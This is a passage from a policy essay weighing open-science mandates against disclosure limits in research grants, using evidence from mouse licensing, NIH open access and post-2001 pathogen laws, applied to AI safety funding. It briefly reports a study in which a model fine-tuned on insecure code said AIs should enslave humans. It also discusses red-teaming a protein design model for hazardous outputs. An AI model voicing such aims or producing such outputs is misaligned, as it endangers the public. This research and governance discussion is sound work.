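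*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared citations to 130 papers that had each introduced one of these mice with citations to 2,041 papers on mice that the agreements did not affect. Annual citations to the first group rose by 30% relative to the second. Most of the extra citations came from senior scientists who had never cited the mouse before. Their citations rose by 38%, while the 13% increase among those who had cited it was not statistically significant. The new citing papers also covered more varied subjects.

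The final version of the study, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016), found that the agreements did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This addresses the worry that scientists will make fewer useful things if they have to give them away. The study's weak point is its small treated group, which included only 28 papers on Cre-lox mice. The 2009 version found no sign that citations were rising before the agreements, but its year-by-year estimates were imprecise.

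The best evidence on papers comes from NIH's 2008 requirement that grantees make their articles free to read. Bryan and Ozcan (2021), in *The Impact of Open Access Mandates on Invention*, found that the share of funded articles available for free rose by 50 percentage points. In the text of patents, where inventors describe the science they used, citations to NIH-funded research rose 12% to 27% after 2008. Patent citations did not change for research without NIH funding, or for NIH-funded articles in journals that the requirement did not affect, so a general rise in patent citations is an unlikely explanation. The main limitation is that a patent citation shows an inventor knew of a paper, but not that the paper led to a useful product. Companies also use a lot of science without patenting anything.

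Academics did not cite the newly free articles more often. *Mandating Access* (2020) compared 600,000 NIH articles with a matched sample and also found only a modest effect on citations in its most credible estimates. Most researchers could probably already read the articles through their universities.

A similar rule at the US Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories had a larger effect on citations in patents. *The impact of open access mandates on scientific research and technological development* (Probst, Lohmann and colleagues, 2023) estimates that citations of the laboratories' research in the text of patents rose by 42%, again with no change in academic citations. Organisations with few patents cited the research 49% more, while the effect on those with many patents was indistinguishable from zero. Researchers mostly complied by depositing manuscripts in free archives rather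 than paying journals, so a requirement like this could survive even if OMB's proposed limits on publication costs took effect.

In all of these cases, people who had lacked access gained the most. Funders should therefore ask who can't currently use a piece of research before paying to make it open.

The wider evidence is limited. *The economic impact of open science* (Tsipouri, Liarti and colleagues, 2025) screened thousands of records and found only 27 studies with evidence of economic effects, four of them on open-source software. It also describes a theoretical argument that researchers who must share their data might collect less of it, or delay a paper until they have finished using the data. Nobody had tested this argument with real data, but it is a good reason to set a deadline for sharing data that doesn't depend on publication.

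### Anthrax and Ebola after 2001

In 2001 and 2002, Congress passed two laws that tightened control over pathogens that could be used as weapons. Laboratories had to guard these pathogens, restrict who handled them and keep detailed records of their use. These were legal duties rather than grant conditions, so researchers could not avoid them by changing funders.

Elizabeth Casman, Beatrice Dias and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella*, a bacterium the laws did not restrict, as a control. According to Graber's *Post-Patriot Act Pathogen Research*, scientists published 17 anthrax papers per $1 million of funding before the laws and three afterwards. The number of Ebola papers per $1 million fell from 14 to six, while the number for *Klebsiella* stayed the same.

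Funding had risen so much that the total number of papers still went up, and more new authors entered the field. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) lists several feared effects that did not appear, including a mass exodus of American scientists and the concentration of research in a few gatekeeper institutions. US Army researchers became more collaborative. But authors left the restricted fields more quickly than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

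The laws had mixed effects on foreign collaboration. American and foreign scientists wrote more papers together on Ebola, but fewer on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The decline is odd because that research should have been the easiest to share. Perhaps scientists avoided anything connected with anthrax, including work that the laws barely restricted. An AI funder that restricts "dangerous models" without defining the term could cause a similar overreaction.

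The drop in papers per dollar is weaker evidence against the laws than it looks. The government was greatly increasing funding for anthrax and Ebola research at the time, and a field usually produces fewer papers per dollar when its budget suddenly grows several-fold. Some of the money pays for buildings, and some goes to newcomers who need years to publish. *Klebsiella* research had no such increase, so comparing it with anthrax and Ebola research can't separate the effect of the laws from the effect of the extra money.

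Interviews give better evidence that the rules themselves slowed researchers down. Grant reports in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that some researchers told Casman their work took twice as long because of the paperwork, and that money for research was going to guards, walls and security cameras. They had to record exact volumes even when they moved a sample between containers in the same laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, said it took her about a month to get clearance for a top-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, a newcomer needed six to nine months just to start training in a less secure one.

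Some of these rules probably made laboratories safer. Checking who may enter a room where Ebola virus is kept is worth some delay, but recording the volume of every transfer seems unlikely to prevent much, because a thief could take a tiny amount of bacteria and grow more.

Counting papers also misses experiments that nobody started. In case studies of American pathogen rules, Berger (2018) distinguishes the direct burdens of compliance, such as staff time, from indirect ones, such as abandoned projects and lost training. The indirect burdens may be larger, but they are much harder to measure. The same is true of the July 2026 pathogen policy, which critics expect to discourage research it doesn't ban.

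### Who can afford the paperwork

American researchers already spend a lot of time on administration. In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of US agencies and research institutions, lead researchers on federal grants estimated that requirements took up about 44% of their research time. The figure was about 42% in 2005 and 2012. These requirements include writing proposals and reports, so much of that time has nothing to do with safety or disclosure. The figure also relies on the researchers' own estimates, and people annoyed by paperwork may be more likely to answer a survey about it.

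A researcher who spends 1,000 hours a year on federally funded projects has about 560 of those hours left for the research itself. A new safety condition that took 20 hours would use nearly 4% of that time. One such condition is tolerable, but five different forms from five funders would take almost a fifth of it. AI funders could avoid much of this extra work by agreeing on one form.

Compliance costs also vary greatly between institutions. Brickley's *Sweeping controls on select agents* reports that, before the stricter pathogen rules took effect, officials expected them to cost each of more than 1,500 institutions between $23,400 and $730,400 in the first year. The range doesn't show whether small institutions paid more in proportion to their budgets, but some costs, such as putting a lock on a room, hardly depend on how many people work there.

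Other evidence suggests that small institutions do struggle more. Stem-cell research recovered less strongly outside the top American universities, and small sponsors of clinical trials submitted reports late.

The problem could be worse in AI safety, where some funders give small grants to independent researchers. The $15,000 of tests in the earlier sample clause would use up 30% of a $50,000 grant. These researchers also have no research office to fill in forms and no lawyer to explain what a disclosure limit means.

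Exempting all small grants would be a mistake, because one person with a rented computer can do dangerous work. A funder should require tests based on the hazard of the work, and pay for them separately so that they don't use up part of a small grant.

### What is different about AI

AI methods spread much faster than engineered mice. In January 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, at Stanford and elsewhere, trained a model to reason through difficult maths problems using only 1,000 worked examples, generated with one of Google's models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips. It needed so little computing because they started from a model whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba had already released.

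At this speed, a two-year restriction like Celera's would cover most of a method's useful life. But other teams might rediscover the method within a few months, and then the restriction would hold back science less than it did in genetics and also protect the public less. It is therefore hard to say whether the 20% to 30% loss that Williams found overestimates or underestimates the loss in AI.

The results on free papers probably apply least to AI. AI researchers already post many of their papers online, where companies and independent researchers can read them without a subscription, so a funder that required free papers would mostly be requiring what people already do. Requiring code, data and weights would change more, because outsiders often lack them. Model weights are like DuPont's mice in this respect, since a scientist can read everything about a mouse and still be unable to do the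 experiment without it.

Some outside scrutiny requires open weights. In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues reported that a model they had trained to write insecure code also behaved badly in unrelated conversations, for example by saying that AIs should enslave humans. They published their data, and by June other researchers had reproduced the effect in open models with as few as half a billion parameters and were looking inside them for the cause, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. This is only one example, but it is consistent with the mouse study, where easier access brought in new people who tried new things.

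Companies have become more secretive about their papers as well as their code. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. The staff mainly described commercial reasons. Grant-funded researchers may therefore be an increasingly important source of results that everyone can check, so a funder that silences them unnecessarily does more harm.

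Safety researchers also withhold results, though nobody appears to have counted how often. The Microsoft researchers who showed that AI could disguise toxins from DNA screening software published their main findings in *Science* in October 2025 but withheld some of the data and code. A biosecurity non-profit called IBBIS controls access to the withheld material. Applicants explain who they are and why they want it, and IBBIS experts decide whether to share it. The material is divided into tiers by how dangerous it is, and IBBIS can release anything that no longer needs protection. Other scientists can therefore still check the work if IBBIS handles requests quickly and fairly.

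### When one grant requires both

Suppose a funder pays a university team to look for prompts that make a biological design model propose dangerous proteins. One clause in the grant requires the team to share all its data and code when it publishes. Another forbids it to release anything that could help someone cause mass harm. The most effective prompts are the paper's strongest evidence and also the most useful to an attacker. If the grant doesn't specify which clause takes priority, the team can't publish without breaking one of them.

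Payment terms and penalties can make this worse. If the final payment depends on public sharing, the team has a financial reason to release the prompts. A team that faces a serious penalty only for releasing something dangerous has good reason to withhold everything, including harmless code that other laboratories need. Deadlines can also clash, for example when a conference publishes the paper in three weeks but the safety reviewer has 60 days to decide.

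NIH grantees can already face conflicting rules on sharing. They may have to share the data their project generates, but the agency's notice on generative models bars them from sharing a model trained on NIH's controlled genomic data.

A funder can remove most of the conflict between the sharing mandate and the disclosure limit by separating deposit from release. The team would put everything in an archive by the deadline, with some files open to the public and others locked. The final payment would depend only on the deposit, so nobody would lose money by locking a dangerous file. Under the grant's terms, the disclosure limit would override the sharing mandate only for files that a reviewer has approved for locking.

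### Making openness the default

The table applies this to the protein project. The team can request restricted access only for the items in the last column, and everything else becomes public on schedule.

| Output | Public by default | What the team may ask to lock |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | On publication | Steps that would let a reader repeat the attack |
| Test scores, including failures | On publication, or when the grant ends if that is sooner | Nothing |
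| Scoring code | With the paper | Nothing |
| Prompts | With the paper | Prompts that still work on a model anyone can use |
| Model weights | With the paper | Weights of any model trained on the hazardous data listed in the grant |

The award terms should name an independent reviewer and a deputy, rather than leave the decision to "the funder". The team would submit a short request identifying the file and the misuse it could enable, and the reviewer would have 14 days to answer. The file would stay locked until the team received an answer. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the request would pass to the deputy, and a second missed deadline would go on a public list. The list should embarrass reviewers into answering, and the lock should prevent the accidental release of a dangerous file.

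Each exception should last six months. For a software flaw, the file could then become public automatically unless the reviewer renewed the exception. For instructions that help someone make a virus, the six-month limit should only require the reviewer to decide again and explain in writing why the danger remains.

The funder should also publish one line for each exception, giving the type of file, the general reason, the reviewer's name and the date of the next decision. Outsiders could then see whether exceptions were becoming routine. The reviewer could leave out the type of file in the few cases where even that might reveal too much.

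Reviewing only requests to lock outputs would take much less time than approving every paper. If a foundation has 40 grants with five outputs each, and teams ask to lock ten of the 200 outputs, the reviewer might spend five hours on each request and two hours on each of its two renewals in the first year. That comes to 90 hours, compared with 480 in the earlier example. These numbers are guesses, and a funder of mainly hazardous research would get far more requests.

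Keeping the exceptions narrow also limits the damage to science. If locking an output reduced later research on it by 25%, in the middle of Williams's range, locking ten of the 200 outputs would reduce later research on the whole collection by a little over 1%, compared with 25% if all of them were locked. This assumes every output is equally useful, but the locked ones may well be those other scientists want most, so vetted researchers should be able to get them.

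Some projects should withhold model weights by default. For example, a team that trains a model on data about how viruses spread between people should not release the weights until a reviewer clears them, because a mistaken release can't be undone. The paper, test scores and scoring code can still follow the ordinary release rule.

Someone also has to look after the locked files after the grant ends. The team may have dispersed and the reviewer may have changed jobs, but vetted scientists will still ask for access, and someone will have to decide whether the danger has passed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment for this purpose. A smaller funder could pay an archive in advance to store the files and make decisions about access for five years, and name the institution that takes over if the archive closes.
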